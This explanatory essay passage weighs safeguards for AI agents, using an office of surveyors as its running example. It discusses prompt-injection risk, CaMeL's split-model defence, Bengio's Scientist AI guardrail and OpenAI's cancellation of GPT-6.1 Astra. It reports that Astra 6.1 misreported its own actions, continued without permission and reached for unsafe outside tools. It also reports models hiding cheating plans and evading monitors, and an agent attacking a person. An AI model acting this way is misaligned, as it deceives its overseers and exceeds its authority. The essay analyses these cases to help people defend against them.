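| Sending and deleting | Read the mail, find the file and draft a reply | Somebody has to check and send each reply |

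The rule covers only one kind of danger. An agent that reads nothing from strangers can still delete the wrong file. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, appears to have complied with the rule, because it read strangers' comments and published posts but ran on its own accounts and had no private data to protect. Willison pointed out that strangers' text and the power to act are enough together to cause harm, and Meta changed the label for that combination on its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

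Developers can sometimes keep more of the agent's abilities by dividing the work. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues describe CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the task from the owner's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and an ordinary program checks where each piece of data came from before letting it leave. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test with guaranteed protection against a defined set of attacks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. CaMeL doesn't remove the flaw in the model, so this result doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues, but it shows that engineers can sometimes contain a fundamental failure with a modest loss of ability.

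### AI that is not an agent

Yoshua Bengio would remove the hazard more completely by building capable AI that is not an agent. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he argues that every scenario in which people lose control of AI involves a system that pursues goals. To do great harm, such a system needs both the ability and the intention. He doubts that anyone will stop AI from becoming more capable, so he wants researchers to remove the intention.

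Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would form hypotheses about how the world works and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. He compares present models to actors, because developers train them to imitate people and then to please them. He proposes a model that works more like a psychologist, who tries to explain what people say. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", the system would record only that the applicant said so, and one of its hypotheses would be that he just wants the job.

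The obvious objection is that a Scientist AI wouldn't do the work agents are built to do. It could tell the surveyors that a message is probably a complaint, but a person would have to file and answer it. Bengio acknowledges that companies have a huge commercial incentive to build systems that can plan and act, because they need such systems to replace some of the work people do.

Bengio answers part of the objection by suggesting that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would predict whether an agent's proposed action would harm someone and block the action if the danger was too high. A predictor doesn't need goals, and Bengio would not trust an agent with this job because the agent might itself deceive people.

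This would keep much of an agent's usefulness, but it ranks lower in the order of safeguards because safety would depend on the guardrail's accuracy rather than on the absence of an agent. In the surveyors' example, an action saves about 17 cents and a wrongful deletion costs $5,000. The guardrail should therefore block any deletion with more than about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being wrong, and checking that its estimates were accurate at that level would take a great many cases. If deletions were recoverable, the average loss would fall to $250 and the limit would rise to 1 in 1,500, so even this guardrail would work better after that simpler redesign.

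Bengio is unsure whether the system can be built ("it's not obvious we can do that"). He also accepts that a very capable AI without goals would still be dangerous in the hands of people who want to do harm. His proposal is therefore a reason to fund research, but it doesn't yet help an office choose an agent.

### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced the choice between accepting and redesigning twice in 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it changed its training conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger isolation and network controls, more monitoring and stricter alignment training. The company restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Constantin reports that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing.

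In September, OpenAI cancelled a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, rather than accept its risk. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, and could do more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in alignment tests. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

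These two faults are worse together. An office can tolerate an agent that sometimes exceeds its instructions if the agent accurately reports what it did, because someone can then fix any problems. If the reports are also unreliable, the office may not discover a problem until a client complains.

OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The phrase suggests that the model came fairly close, so giving up the planned release is better evidence of restraint than refusing to release a plainly dangerous model would have been. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

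Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects that a private company should not have been the one to make it. The objection is weak against this refusal, since a company needs nobody's permission to withhold its own product. It is a stronger objection to the leaders having the power to decide, because they could have approved the release and exposed millions of people to the risk without giving them a say. A risk is consciously accepted only if whoever owns the decision is entitled to accept it, and OpenAI's leadership can speak for its shareholders more easily than for people like the neighbor.

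### When redesign is the worse choice

A redesign can hide a risk without reducing it. Bengio mentions research by OpenAI in which developers penalized a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning. The model learned to cheat without writing the plans down, which left people with less warning than before.

GPT-6 Astra may show a milder version of this problem. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, it respected safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its written reasoning revealed less about its behavior. It could sometimes evade the monitors under adversarial conditions. The safety training may not have caused this loss of visibility, since more capable models may become harder to monitor for other reasons. The surveyors can avoid a simple form of the same mistake by logging every deletion that their new system blocks or reverses. Otherwise they would see fewer lost files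 and might conclude that the agent had learned to make better choices.

A redesign can also move a risk to someone else. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. They made kitchens much safer, but decades later scientists discovered that they were destroying the ozone layer. On a smaller scale, recoverable deletion would reduce the office's data loss but might leave its clients more exposed to a leak. At 4,800 deletions a year, the 90-day store would hold about 1,200 files, including some that clients believe no longer exist, and a thief who broke into it could read them all. The office could encrypt the store, or keep the most sensitive files for less time.

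Finally, a redesign can stop people from learning what an agent can do. If the surveyors remove the agent's ability to delete messages, they will never find out whether it could handle deletion. Giving up that knowledge is reasonable when a mistake would be permanent, but not when mistakes do little harm. Twenty misfiled messages a month, at ten minutes each, cost the office about $1,600 a year, and the office may learn from each one which instructions confuse the agent. Taking filing away from the agent would prevent those errors, but it would also remove much of the reason for having an agent.
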